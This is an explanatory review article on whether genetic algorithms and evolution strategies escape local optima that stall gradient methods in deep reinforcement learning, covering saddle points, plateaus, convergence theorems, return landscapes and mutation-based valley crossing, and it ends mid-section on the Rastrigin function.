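# Does gradient-free optimisation escape local optima that stop gradient methods? The evidence from deep reinforcement learning

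## The claim and the methods it compares

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body, and receives rewards, which are numbers that measure how well it is doing. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions, and training means finding good values for the network's weights, often several million of them. Most training methods compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights improves performance fastest. Gradient-free methods change the weights at random and keep the changes that work. A hypothesis from 2017 is that random changes can move a network past points where a gradient method stays stuck.

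A few terms recur throughout the subject. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. One run of the task from start to finish, a single game for instance, is an episode, and the total reward collected in it is the return. Write θ for the full list of the network's weights. Training then tries to maximise

J(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ],

where r₁ to rₙ are the rewards at the successive steps of an episode and E is the average over many episodes played with those weights. The average is there because the game may contain chance and the policy may pick some actions at random. Sigaud and Stulp (2018), in *Policy Search in Continuous Action Domains*, treat J as a black box: one can put in weights, run an episode and read off a return, but there is no formula to differentiate. Any method that follows the gradient of the return has to estimate it from samples.

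Each setting of θ is a point in parameter space, and J(θ) is the height at that point. A local optimum is a point that no small change of the weights improves, although better points exist elsewhere. Stanley and Clune (2017), in *Welcoming the Era of Deep Neuroevolution*, describe an example from an Atari submarine game. The agent learned never to surface for oxygen, because surfacing temporarily interrupts scoring, and so it missed the much higher scores it could have reached by surfacing in time. Much of the older literature uses the term "local minima" because it deals with networks that minimise an error, or loss. Reinforcement learning maximises a return and so has local maxima, which are the same problem with the sign reversed.

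### The hypothesis

In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) at Uber AI Labs used a simple genetic algorithm (GA) to train networks of more than four million weights to play Atari games. They found the GA roughly as good overall as three well-known gradient methods, and their discussion section offers several possible reasons. One is that a GA might do better when local optima are in the way, because a mutation can "jump over them" and land on better weights beyond. They say a gradient method needs some extra device to get past local optima, such as momentum, which carries part of the earlier steps over into the next one. Riddle (1998) compares momentum to a ball that keeps rolling through small local minima and flat stretches where it would otherwise stop.

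The wording is cautious ("might", "if"), and the same sentence includes the caveat that one of the three rival methods, the evolution strategy (ES), used Adam, an optimiser that includes momentum. So on any game where the GA beat ES, a lack of momentum cannot be the reason. Either momentum was too weak to overcome the obstacle, or the obstacle was not a local optimum.

Such and colleagues also suggested other explanations for the GA's results. Gradient methods might be held up by saddle points, where the gradient is zero although some directions still lead up, or by gradient estimates too noisy to follow. Good policies might be so common near the usual starting weights that dense sampling there is enough to find them. Or the GA might explore better, since a mutated network keeps the same weights for a whole episode and therefore behaves consistently from one step to the next. Stanley and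 Clune, writing on behalf of the same laboratory, added that search in very high dimensions seems less susceptible to local optima. That fits poorly with the idea that the GA jumps over local optima, since having fewer of them would leave it less to jump over.

The idea was old by then. Montana and Davis (1989), in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms*, sought weights close to the global optimum. They reported that a genetic algorithm (GA) outperformed backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing a network's gradient, at classifying sonar images. Kitano (1990), in *Empirical Studies on the Speed of Convergence of Neural Network Training using Genetic Algorithms*, found that a GA at best matched fast versions of backpropagation in very small networks and fell far behind in larger ones, of up to about 165 weights. At the end of the 1990s, Yao still wrote in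 *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks* that backpropagation often gets trapped in a local minimum and that evolutionary algorithms are less prone to this.

### What each method does with experience

All the methods in the 2017 comparison play episodes and then change weights, but they differ in how much of an episode they use and how they use it.

DQN, short for deep Q-network, learns to predict returns rather than adjusting a policy directly. For each action available in a given state, its network predicts the return that will follow, called the Q-value, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest one. Using a batch of stored steps, DQN compares each prediction with the reward received plus the highest prediction for the next state, and backpropagation changes the weights to narrow the gap. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (posted online in 2011) distinguishes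 between searching over value functions, as DQN does, and searching over policies. The distinction matters for local optima because DQN's updates aim to minimise a prediction error, so the point where it stops need not be a local maximum of J.

Policy gradient methods work on the policy itself. The network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent draws its actions from those probabilities. After a batch of episodes the method makes actions that preceded high returns more likely. In symbols, it follows an estimate of

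∇J(θ) = E[R · ∇ log p(a; θ)],

where R is the return and p(a; θ) is the probability the network gave to the sequence of actions a. A3C, the version in the Uber comparison, runs many copies of the agent in parallel and subtracts a learned forecast of the return, so that an action counts as good only if things went better than expected. PPO, a later and very widely used version, takes several steps on the same batch but limits how far they can shift the action probabilities.

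*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI, 2017) describes a form of ES that adds random noise to the policy's weights instead of its actions. It makes many noisy copies of one weight vector, runs an episode with each, and moves the original along the average of the noise, weighted by the returns. The update uses only each episode's return, so it doesn't matter when the individual rewards arrived.

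The GA keeps a population of separate weight vectors. It plays episodes with each, keeps the best as parents, and fills the next generation with copies of the parents plus random noise. It uses even less of the experience than ES does, because the scores determine only which vectors become parents, and every parent is equally likely to be copied, whatever its score.

Random search draws weight vectors independently from the distribution used to initialise a new network, and keeps the best one. Sigaud and Stulp call this "truly random search", because optimisation researchers also use "random search" for gradient-free methods that build on earlier samples. It is a useful control for the GA because anything the GA achieves beyond random search on the same budget must come from selection and mutation.

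### Two meanings of "gradient-free"

ES is hard to classify as either gradient-free or gradient-based. Salimans and colleagues present it as black-box optimisation and list the advantages of not calculating gradients, yet their algorithm moves the weights along what they call "a stochastic gradient estimate". Both descriptions are fair, because ES never backpropagates through the network but does estimate which direction increases the return. It does this by making many small changes to the weights and recording how the return responds, which is close to the textbook method of finite differences.

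Researchers disagree on whether OpenAI's evolution strategy (ES) is gradient-free. Sigaud and Stulp list it among the main gradient-free algorithms. Such and colleagues count it as gradient-based and call the genetic algorithm (GA) "truly gradient-free", and *A coevolutionary approach to deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) makes the same distinction.

| Method | Uses backpropagation | Gradient it follows |
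|---|---|---|
| DQN | yes | that of the error in its predicted returns |
| Policy gradients (A3C, PPO) | yes | that of the average return, estimated from noise in the actions |
| ES | no | that of the average return over noisy copies of the weights |
| GA | no | none |
| Random search | no | none |

The stricter definition of "gradient method" is the right one for the jumping hypothesis. It covers any method that changes the weights along a computed or estimated slope, including ES. If ES beats PPO on some task, the result supports training without backpropagation, but it doesn't show that jumping helps, because both methods follow a slope. ES does, however, follow the slope of a blurred version of J, and blurring can remove a small obstacle so that ES gets past it without jumping.

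### Three claims that often travel together

The 2017 conjecture has hardened in the retelling. *Acceleration for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Parallel and Distributed Computing* (2024), a survey, describes the Atari results as revealing that the GA deals better with local optima by jumping across them. That sentence runs together three claims, any of which could be true while the next is false:

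- Gradient-free methods score higher than gradient methods on some tasks.
- On those tasks, the gradient methods have come to rest at local optima.
- The gradient-free methods do better because their mutations jump over those optima.

Ordinary benchmarking can test whether one method scores higher than another. The methods need the same tasks, the same network and comparable budgets, with enough independent runs to tell a real difference from luck. Such and colleagues call their game-by-game comparisons preliminary because they could not do enough runs. It also matters which versions of the algorithms are compared. Yao attributed the contradictory results in the early literature at least partly to mismatched comparisons. Some studies compared a classical GA with a fast version of backpropagation, and others compared a fast evolutionary algorithm with classical backpropagation.

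A low score isn't enough to show that a gradient method is at a local optimum; someone has to examine the weights where it stopped. A natural test is to add many small random changes to those weights and measure the average return of each over enough episodes to average out the noise. On an ordinary slope, about half of all very small changes raise the return, while at a local optimum none do. If the return barely moves whatever the change, the method is on a plateau. However, a saddle point with only a handful of rising directions among four million will give the same result as a local optimum, and only a calculation of the curvature would reveal those directions. A check that takes less computation is to let the method continue with a much larger batch of episodes. If the return starts rising again, noise was probably the problem.

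Even if the gradient method is at a local optimum, it doesn't follow that jumping explains the GA's better result. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, note that a few repetitions of a gradient method from different starting points may be enough to find the global minimum. A GA already does something similar, since its first generation on Atari consisted of a thousand random networks, while a single gradient run has one starting point. A fair control would therefore spend the same budget on restarting the gradient method. Random search is another useful control. On a few games, its best network outscored networks trained by gradient methods, even though random search involves no mutation and so no jumps.

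Direct evidence would have to come from the GA's family trees. A researcher could take a parent and a better-scoring child and measure the average return at points along the straight line between their weights. A dip along the line would show that the mutation crossed a valley, while a steady rise would show that small uphill steps would have reached the same place. Such and colleagues store each evolved network as one random seed for its starting weights and one for every mutation since, so a program can rebuild every ancestor exactly, but they don't report these measurements. A second experiment would start the GA from weights where a gradient method had stopped improving, use the mutation size from training, and count how often the GA finds something better. The gradient method, with momentum switched on, would get the same start and the same number of episodes.

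## Where gradient methods stall in reinforcement learning

A local optimum is only one of several reasons a gradient method can stop improving. The reason matters for the jumping hypothesis, because a mutation can jump over a valley only where one exists.

- A local optimum can be as simple as doing nothing. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Policy Optimization*, built control tasks where this is the case. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and otherwise paid a small penalty for effort. An agent that does nothing scores zero, and an agent that moves a little without reaching the goal scores less.
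- A saddle point still has directions that lead up, but a gradient method can be slow to leave it.
- On a plateau the gradient is zero or tiny across a whole region, so the method barely moves.
- A cliff is a sudden drop close to the current weights. A step that is slightly too long can land at the bottom, possibly on a plateau.
- Noise can hide a perfectly good slope. If returns vary a lot from one episode to the next, the estimated gradient may point almost anywhere.

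### Saddle points in high dimensions

*On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2014) argues that saddle points are a much bigger problem than local minima when a network has many weights. At a point where the gradient of the error is zero, the error can curve upwards or downwards along each of N perpendicular directions, where N is the number of weights. (These curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.) The point is a local minimum if the error curves upwards in all N directions, and a saddle if it curves upwards in some and downwards in others. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them curve upwards would be 2⁻ᴺ, about one in a million for 20 weights and effectively zero for four million.

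The directions are not independent, and the full argument relies on a result from statistical physics about random error functions. In such functions, the share of downward directions at a zero-gradient point rises with the error. A point with almost no downward directions therefore almost certainly has an error close to the lowest possible, so nearly all local minima are nearly as good as the global one.

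Gradient descent eventually leaves a saddle, because the slope points away from it along the downward directions, but this may take a long time. The step size has to be small enough not to overshoot in the direction with the sharpest curvature. If that curvature is 1,000 times the curvature along the way out, the distance from the saddle grows by only about 0.1% per step, and it takes roughly 7,000 steps to get a thousand times further away. Meanwhile the training curve is flat, just as it would be at a local minimum.

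A network's error is not a random function, so the argument needs support from actual networks. Pascanu and colleagues cite a 1989 proof by Baldi and Hornik that a network with one hidden layer of linear units has saddle points but no local minima other than the global one. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up by largely the same group, reported that a method designed to escape saddles trained deep and recurrent networks better than the alternatives. This result fits the theory but is only indirect evidence for it.

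Such and colleagues accept this account for supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, but say local optima remain an issue in reinforcement learning because rewards can mislead the agent. The argument from counting directions applies equally to a policy network with four million weights and an image classifier of that size, so any difference has to come from the objective.

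### When the policy chooses its own data

A reinforcement learning agent sees only what its own actions lead to. If its policy rarely takes some path, that path contributes little to the gradient, however large the reward at the end of it. In supervised learning the training data are fixed, so a network that gets every picture of a cat wrong will still see cats in the next batch.

A small example makes this concrete. An agent takes a safe option with probability 1 − p and gets a reward of 1. With probability p it takes a risky path, which pays 10 if the agent then makes the right second choice and nothing otherwise. It makes the right choice with probability q. The average return is

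J = (1 − p) + 10pq.

Suppose an agent takes a risky path with probability p and then makes the right second choice with probability q. The best policy has p = q = 1 and a return of 10. But raising p only helps if 10q is greater than 1, the return from avoiding the path. While q is below 0.1, the agent does better by avoiding the risky path, and then it gets less practice at the second choice.

Suppose a network controls the two probabilities through softmax parameters, as policy networks with discrete actions usually do. With two options this means p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) and q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇ), and training adjusts a and b. Exact gradient ascent in very small steps gives

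da/dt = (10q − 1)·p(1 − p) and db/dt = 10p·q(1 − q),

where t is the number of steps times the step size. When p and q are small, these become

dp/dt ≈ (10q − 1)p² and dq/dt ≈ 10pq².

Start at p = 0.1 and q = 0.01. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

p ≈ 10q · exp(1/(10q) − 10).

So p falls until q reaches 0.1, which takes roughly 16,000 time units. By then p is e⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,000. It then starts to rise, and about 8,000 units later the agent takes the risky path almost every time.

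This problem has no local optimum, because a small increase in b raises the return at every finite setting of the weights. Most people would still conclude from the learning curve that the agent had reached one. The return starts at 0.91, gets within about 1% of 1 in the first 100 time units, and then stays flat for more than 20,000. The agent is on a plateau that it created by learning to avoid the risky path.

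The length of the plateau depends heavily on the starting point. If q starts at 0.005 instead of 0.01, p falls to about 1 in 90 million, and the turnaround comes after nearly 180 million time units.

All of this assumes exact gradients, and estimating them from sampled episodes makes things worse. At the start, only one episode in 1,000 ends with the reward of 10. When p is at its lowest, a batch of 1,000 episodes has an 88% chance of containing no risky episode. Every return in such a batch is 1, so a method that subtracts the expected return, as A3C does, computes a gradient of exactly zero. When the agent tries the risky path, it fails nine times out of ten, and each failure lowers p further. One run could escape the local optimum through a lucky early success, while another run with the same settings keeps getting a return of 1 until the budget runs out.

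### What the convergence theorems assume

Proofs that policy gradient methods reach the best policy rely on strong assumptions. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) studied "tabular" softmax policies, which have a separate parameter for every action in every state and no neural network. They proved that gradient ascent converges to the optimal policy from any starting parameters if the step size is small, the gradients are exact, and episodes have some chance of starting in every state. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, and they left open whether it still holds when episodes never start in some states.

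The formula for the gradient explains why the starting states matter. For action a in state s,

∂J/∂θ(s,a) ∝ d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s,a),

where d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in that state, π(a|s) is the probability of the action, and A(s,a) is how much better the action is than the policy's average there. If either of the first two factors is close to zero, the gradient is too, even if the action would be a huge improvement. In the example above, d(s) for the second choice is simply p. If some episodes started directly at the second choice, q would improve whatever happened to p, and the long plateau would disappear. An Atari game normally starts at the beginning.

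Without that coverage, the gradient can almost vanish while the policy is still far from optimal. Agarwal and colleagues show this with a chain of H + 2 states that has a single reward at the far end. In most states the agent has four actions, only one of which moves it forward. If the policy picks that action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4) once the chain is long enough. For H = 600 that is less than 10⁻⁷¹. Many higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature to escape saddle points won't help either. Sampled gradients will almost always be exactly zero, because random exploration almost never reaches the reward. The difficulty is specific to methods that follow the gradient of the return, since other reinforcement learning algorithms, which explore systematically, can solve this chain in a reasonable number of steps.

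Good coverage of the starting states is still not enough to make convergence fast. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021), the policy starts out uniform, episodes start uniformly across all states, and the gradients are exact. There are at most three actions per state. Even so, the number of steps needed to get reasonably close to the optimum can be at least

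(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ))),

where η is the step size, |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The discount factor γ, which is just below 1, sets how much future rewards count: a reward k steps ahead has weight γᵏ. The double exponent comes from a chain of states that the method learns one after another. Each state takes at least about as long as the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, a wait of 1,000 steps leads to one of about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. The p–q example has a single wait of this sort, since p cannot recover until q has improved.

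The two results don't conflict. Gradient ascent gets there in the limit, but the limit may be irrelevant to anyone with a finite budget.

Natural policy gradient, a different gradient method, avoids this problem. It measures the size of a step by how much it changes the agent's behaviour, which cancels the factor d(s). Agarwal and colleagues show that, with exact gradients, it gets within ε of the optimal return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, however many states there are. In the p–q example, b now rises at a constant rate of 10 and a changes at a rate of 10q − 1. From the same starting point, p falls only to about 0.088 and starts rising after 0.24 time units. (Time units aren't strictly comparable between the two methods, because a natural-gradient step changes the policy much more.) Li and colleagues note that natural policy gradient underlies PPO. A plateau of this kind is not in itself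 a reason to give up gradients, although a real agent would still have to find the reward of 10 by chance before it could learn from it.

In *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023) proved that, for tabular policies and certain wide networks, the set of policies with a return of at least λ is connected for every λ. A continuous path therefore links any two policies in this "superlevel set" without the return dropping below λ. This rules out an isolated peak lower than the best one, because every path from that peak to a better policy would first have to lower the return.

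The theorem doesn't apply to the Atari networks, so it can't rule out valleys that an optimiser would have to jump. It requires the first layer of the network to have at least twice as many units as the environment has states, which Zeng and colleagues call impractical for large state spaces. Their conditions also exclude the standard ReLU units in the Atari networks, although they allow a variant called leaky ReLU. The do-nothing optimum in the control tasks of Ma and colleagues doesn't contradict the theorem, because those tasks have continuous states and actions and the theorem covers only finite ones.

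Even where the theorem holds, a gradient method may not find the path. Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with a volcano-shaped function. Its superlevel sets are connected and all points on the rim are equally high, but the gradient is zero at the centre of the crater.

### Measured return landscapes

Several groups have examined the return around policies found by gradient methods. They usually change a trained network's weights along one or two directions and plot the return at each point. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) used such plots to compare two ways of controlling simulated bodies. The plots had far fewer separate peaks when the search was over the weights of a policy network than when it was over the sequence of forces to apply. But such plots show at most two of thousands or millions of directions, so a saddle can easily look like a peak if neither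 direction leads upwards.

In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) plotted the reward surface around PPO agents in 27 environments. Easy tasks had broad, smooth peaks, while Atari games with rare rewards had large flat regions or very spiky ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, Solaris and Venture, the plots showed points near the agent with higher returns that training had not found. These points are not reliable evidence of local optima because the measurements are too noisy. The standard error of a plotted point averaged 65% of the mean return in Montezuma's Revenge, 32% in Venture and 21% in Solaris. With about a thousand or more points in each plot, some would stand out by chance.

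The same noise affects training. In Montezuma's Revenge, the standard deviation of the return was about 5.6 times its mean. Measuring the average return of a single policy to within 10% would take around 3,000 episodes, and a gradient method has to detect much smaller differences between policies.

Sullivan and colleagues also followed the gradient itself, estimated from a million steps of play, and found cliffs in almost every environment. They counted a drop as a cliff if the return fell by at least half within a short distance, and by at least a quarter of the full range of returns in that plot. To check that cliffs affect training, they picked 12 saved networks near cliffs and 12 others, and trained each one briefly with PPO and with A2C, a close relative of A3C, under eight combinations of settings. Near cliffs, A2C lost reward in all eight, by between 0.3% and 8.5%, while away from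 cliffs it gained reward in seven. PPO's average return never changed by more than 0.4% in either group. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that PPO avoids cliffs. They may be right, but PPO also gained almost nothing away from cliffs, so it may simply have changed the networks less. Some of the learning rates were also much higher than usual, so we can't tell from this experiment how often cliffs matter in ordinary training.

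A related problem is that the return can vary wildly between almost identical networks. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, took 600 policies from PPO and two other gradient methods, TD3 and SAC. For each policy they made 1,000 separate single updates, each from a different batch of data, and measured the return after each one. For some policies, up to roughly 10% of the updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. In simulated walking tasks, the failing policy usually moved just like the successful one until it suddenly made a misstep. Two policies with the same average return could differ greatly in how often this happened. (*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) has since compared how far networks trained by different methods can be perturbed before they fail.)

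*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) offers a mathematical explanation for such sensitivity. In a chaotic system, the gap between two nearly identical runs grows exponentially, by a factor of eᵏ at each step. If the gap grows faster than the discount factor γ shrinks later rewards (k > −ln γ), the return may have no gradient. For γ = 0.99, the threshold is growth of only about 1% per step. Above it, a weight change of size δ can change the return by an amount proportional to δ raised to the power (−ln γ)/k. With γ = 0.99 and k = 0.1, that power is about 0.1, so in the worst case, making the weight change 1,000 times smaller only halves its effect.

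The theorem covers tasks that have continuous states and never end. Wang and colleagues point out that the return is smooth if episodes have a fixed length and the physics is differentiable, or if there are finitely many states. Rahn and colleagues' walking tasks last 1,000 time steps, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But a slope that holds only over a tiny distance is little use to a method that makes updates of ordinary size.

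The training algorithm also affects how much the return varies. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) repeated the single-update measurement for PPO on four simulated bodies. The standard deviation of the return after an update ranged from 106 for the four-legged Ant to 799 for the two-legged Walker2D. They suspected that PPO's critic, which forecasts returns, was responsible. In Walker2D, variation in the critic's forecasts correlated with variation in the actual returns at only 0.20, compared with 0.74 in HalfCheetah. Replacing the critic with one that predicts a whole distribution of returns, and penalising extreme outcomes, cut the standard deviation in Walker2D from 799 to 196. The same change raised it from 265 to 413 in HalfCheetah, where the original critic already tracked the returns fairly well.

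Random actions can smooth the objective. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) describes experiments in a small grid world where the researchers could compute the gradient exactly. Optimisation was still difficult, so noisy gradient estimates were not the only problem, and making the policy more random led to better solutions. According to *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), however, smoothing also moves the objective away from the original, so its best policy may not be the best for the actual task.

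Rahn and colleagues also made the measurements that come closest to finding valleys. They took pairs of TD3 policies with similar returns and measured the return along the straight line between their weights. The return usually collapsed partway along the line if the policies came from different training runs, but typically did not if they came from the same run. A curved path between separate runs might still avoid the valley, as it does in the networks covered by the connectedness theorem. And because the policies in each pair had similar returns, the valleys don't show that either run had stopped short of a better policy.

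## How mutation and selection cross a valley

A gradient-free method can cross a valley in the return by jumping, where a single mutation carries a network from one side to the other, or by walking, where a worse offspring survives selection and its descendants reach the far side. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) refers to jumping as global sampling and to walking as non-elitist selection. (An elitist algorithm never discards the best solution it has found.) The 2017 hypothesis is about jumping, and the GA's settings determine how far it can jump.

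### The algorithm step by step

Such and colleagues deliberately chose a very simple GA. On Atari it works as follows:

1. Create 1,000 networks with random weights.
2. Play one game with each network and record the score.
3. Make the T = 20 highest-scoring networks the parents.
4. Choose an elite. Play 30 more games with each of the ten best candidates, including the previous elite, and pick the one with the highest average.
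5. Create 1,000 offspring. For each one, copy a randomly chosen parent and add noise to every weight: θ′ = θ + σε, where ε is a list of independent standard normal numbers and σ = 0.002.
6. Add an unchanged copy of the elite and return to step 2.

The GA never mixes the weights of two parents (crossover), and σ stays the same for the whole run. Such and colleagues picked these settings from 36 combinations tried on six of the games. Only the elite is chosen by its score over many episodes, so the other parents may have been selected because of one lucky episode.

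### How far a mutation jumps

The noise in different weights is independent, so the squares add up and a mutation of d weights has a length of about σ√d. With four million weights, this is 0.002 × 2,000 = 4. Almost no mutation is shorter than 3.99 or longer than 4.01. For comparison, the weight vector of a newly initialised network has a length of about 26.

That length is spread over four million directions. Along any one direction chosen in advance, the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of only 0.002. Suppose all the parents sit on a peak, and the only better region starts some distance away in one direction. The table shows how often an offspring gets that far.

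| Distance to the better region | Chance per offspring | Crossings with 1,000 offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ (0.004) | 2.3% | 23 per generation |
| 3σ (0.006) | 0.135% | 1.35 per generation |
| 4σ (0.008) | 1 in 32,000 | one every 32 generations |
| 5σ (0.010) | 3 in 10 million | one every 3,500 generations |
| 6σ (0.012) | 1 in a billion | one every million generations |

Even the longest Atari runs, of six billion frames, lasted only 348 to 1,834 generations. If the GA spent an entire run on one peak, the chance of a single 5σ crossing would be about 10% over 348 generations and 41% over 1,834.

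A valley is even harder to jump if crossing it requires several specific changes at once. If an offspring has to move 3σ in each of two perpendicular directions, the average wait is about 550 generations. With three directions, it is about 400,000 generations.

Extra exits make a valley easier to cross. If the better region starts 5σ away in each of 10,000 perpendicular directions, about three offspring per generation reach it. In the extreme case, a narrow valley surrounds the peak and better policies lie beyond it in a good share of all directions. The relevant distance is then the mutation's full length of 4, and the GA crosses easily. In the theory of search over bit strings, *Stagnation Detection Meets Fast Mutation* (2022) likewise gives shorter crossing times when several improving solutions lie at the same distance. Such and colleagues took the GA's success to mean that better policies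 are unexpectedly dense around good ones, which would provide many exits.

So the GA can jump a valley about 4σ wide in one direction, or a wider one with exits in a great many directions. It is unlikely to jump a wide valley with few exits. A distance of 4σ is only 0.008, less than a typical starting weight in the network's largest layer, which is about 0.011.

An offspring that reaches the far side may still not replace the elite, because its mutation also adds noise in all the other directions. If moving a distance x from the peak in a typical direction lowers the return by ½hx², the whole mutation lowers it by about ½hσ²d = 8h. All the offspring lose roughly this much, so one that has crossed can still outrank the others. But it replaces the elite only if the region it has found is better by more than 8h. If most weights barely affect the return, h is tiny and this loss hardly matters.

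Larger mutations don't avoid the problem. Doubling σ would make a 5σ valley only 2.5 standard deviations wide, so about six offspring in 1,000 would cross it, but it would also quadruple the penalty to 32h.

Selection can also remove an offspring that has reached a taller peak. If the offspring lands near the foot, it may score worse than networks at the top of the old peak and be removed before its descendants can climb. *The effect of elitist fitness-based selection on the escape from local optima* describes how elitist selection can reject exploratory solutions. Its author, Chen, also argues that claims about escaping local optima are poorly tested and often rest on imprecise definitions.

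### Walking through the valley

The GA is only partly elitist. It copies one network unchanged into the next generation, but the other 19 parents only have to outscore most of their own generation, and they can score lower than the parents they came from. Scores within a lineage can therefore fall for several generations.

How long a lineage can survive in the valley depends on the valley's depth relative to how much scores vary by chance from game to game. Suppose the networks on the peak all have the same average score, and individual games vary around it with a standard deviation of s. The top 2%, which become parents, then score at least 2.05s above that average. An offspring whose own average is lower by s must beat it by 3.05s to become a parent, which reduces its chance from 2% to 0.11%. Each parent has about 50 offspring, so at this depth an average of only 0.06 of them become parents,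 and the lineage soon dies out.

In a valley only 0.1s deep, each parent produces an average of 0.78 offspring that become parents themselves. After ten generations, a lineage's expected size is about 8% of its starting size. But 20 parents produce new offspring every generation, so some lineages should last long enough to cross. A random walk in steps of σ takes around 25 generations to drift 5σ, so crossing a shallow valley in small steps is much faster than waiting 3,500 generations for a single mutation to jump across.

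*How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation* (Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues, 2017) proves a version of this contrast for strings of n bits. The valley is a path along which each string differs from the next by one bit. The score falls from d₁ to 0 over ℓ₁ steps, then rises over ℓ₂ steps to d₂, which is higher than d₁.

They first analysed a simple elitist algorithm, the (1+1) EA, which flips each bit with probability 1/n and keeps the result unless it is worse. To get across, it has to reach a point at least as high as the start in a single mutation. This takes on the order of n^ℓ* attempts, where

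ℓ* = ℓ₁ + ⌈d₁ℓ₂/d₂⌉

is the distance to the nearest such point. The depth of the valley doesn't matter except through this distance.

The Metropolis algorithm walks instead. It flips one random bit at a time, accepts every improvement, and accepts a loss of size Δ with probability e^(−αΔ). Its crossing time is roughly

n·e^(αd₁) + n·ℓ₂,

with some slack in the exponent. Here the depth d₁ is what hurts. Take a string of about 1,000 bits and a valley that drops by 3 over three steps and then rises by 4 over four. Ignoring constant factors, the (1+1) EA needs about 10¹⁸ attempts, while Metropolis with α = 1 needs fewer than 100,000. Oliveto and colleagues also joined many equal valleys into a chain with steadily rising peaks, and found that the time Metropolis takes grows only in proportion to the number of valleys.

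The advantage of walking depends on the shape of the problem, though. On this path, a random step is as likely to go forwards as backwards. Oliveto and colleagues contrast the path with an earlier test function, Cliff, where most mutations near the optimum lead away from it. On Cliff, an algorithm that accepts worse solutions was only slightly faster than the (1+1) EA. Improving a network that already plays well is probably more like Cliff, since a random change is more likely to damage the network than improve it.

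### Jump functions, heavy tails and crossover

Theorists often study jumping with "jump functions", which score a string of n bits by its number of ones, except that strings with fewer than k zeros score badly unless they are all ones. An algorithm easily gets down to k zeros and then has to flip exactly those k bits together.

Standard evolutionary algorithms need at least on the order of nᵏ evaluations whatever their population size, according to *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020). This is true whether parents compete with their offspring or are always discarded after one generation, so discarding the best solutions doesn't help here. It does help on other problems, such as one with a long series of valleys, each only two bits wide. On that problem, according to *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021),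 a broad class of elitist algorithms needs at least on the order of n³ evaluations, and Metropolis is significantly faster.

Occasional very large mutations make jumping easier. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (2017) describes an algorithm that draws a new mutation rate for each offspring from a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which large values are rare but not negligible. With a jump of eight bits, this made the (1+1) EA at least 2,000 times faster on every string length tested, from 20 to 150 bits. But the speed-up depends on the size of the jump, and for a fixed jump of k bits the time still grows as nᵏ, where n is the string length.

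The Atari GA's noise has very thin tails by comparison. If one offspring in 100 had noise ten times larger, a 5σ valley would be half a standard deviation wide for that offspring, and about three in 1,000 offspring would cross. But those large mutations would have a length of 40, well over the initial parameter vector's length of 26, so most of them would probably wreck the policy. *Lower Bounds for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms via Negative Multiplicative Drift* (2020) contains a similar warning that high mutation rates can be destructive, particularly for non-elitist algorithms.

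Crossover is another way to cross a valley. Two parents stuck on a jump function may have their zeros in different places, and a child that takes the right bits from each can have fewer zeros than either. The best result for a standard algorithm with crossover reduces the time to the order of nᵏ⁻¹. Such and colleagues left crossover out for simplicity, so it can't explain their results. It might also work poorly on networks, since Rahn and colleagues found valleys between separately trained policies, which suggests that mixing the weights of unrelated networks would often produce a bad one.

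### Why a population has to stay diverse

Crossover only helps if the parents differ, and a population can only search several hills at once if its members differ. The GA starts with 1,000 unrelated networks, but the surviving networks soon all descend from just one of them. Even if survival were random, any two of the 20 parents would have a 1 in 20 chance of sharing a parent in the previous generation, and on average all 20 would descend from a single network less than 40 generations back. Differences in score speed this up.

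For most of a run, then, the GA searches around one lineage. Its 1,000 offspring all come from closely related parents, and it no longer explores the hills where the other starting networks were.

A larger population makes it more likely that a network on the best hill survives the early generations. *Revisiting Evolutionary Algorithms with On-the-Fly Population Size Adjustment* describes a GA that runs populations of several sizes side by side on artificial problems with many peaks. The average population size that found the highest peak was about 183 with 50 peaks and 283 with 100. In individual runs, it ranged from eight members to 2,048, with the largest taking around 800,000 evaluations. The paper attributes much of the success to having several populations. Each is in effect an independent run, so the advantage is the same as that of restarting a gradient method.

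### Population size on the Rastrigin function

The usual test of search among many local optima is the Rastrigin function, a smooth bowl covered in regular ripples:

F(y) = Σ [yᵢ² + A(1 − cos(αyᵢ))].

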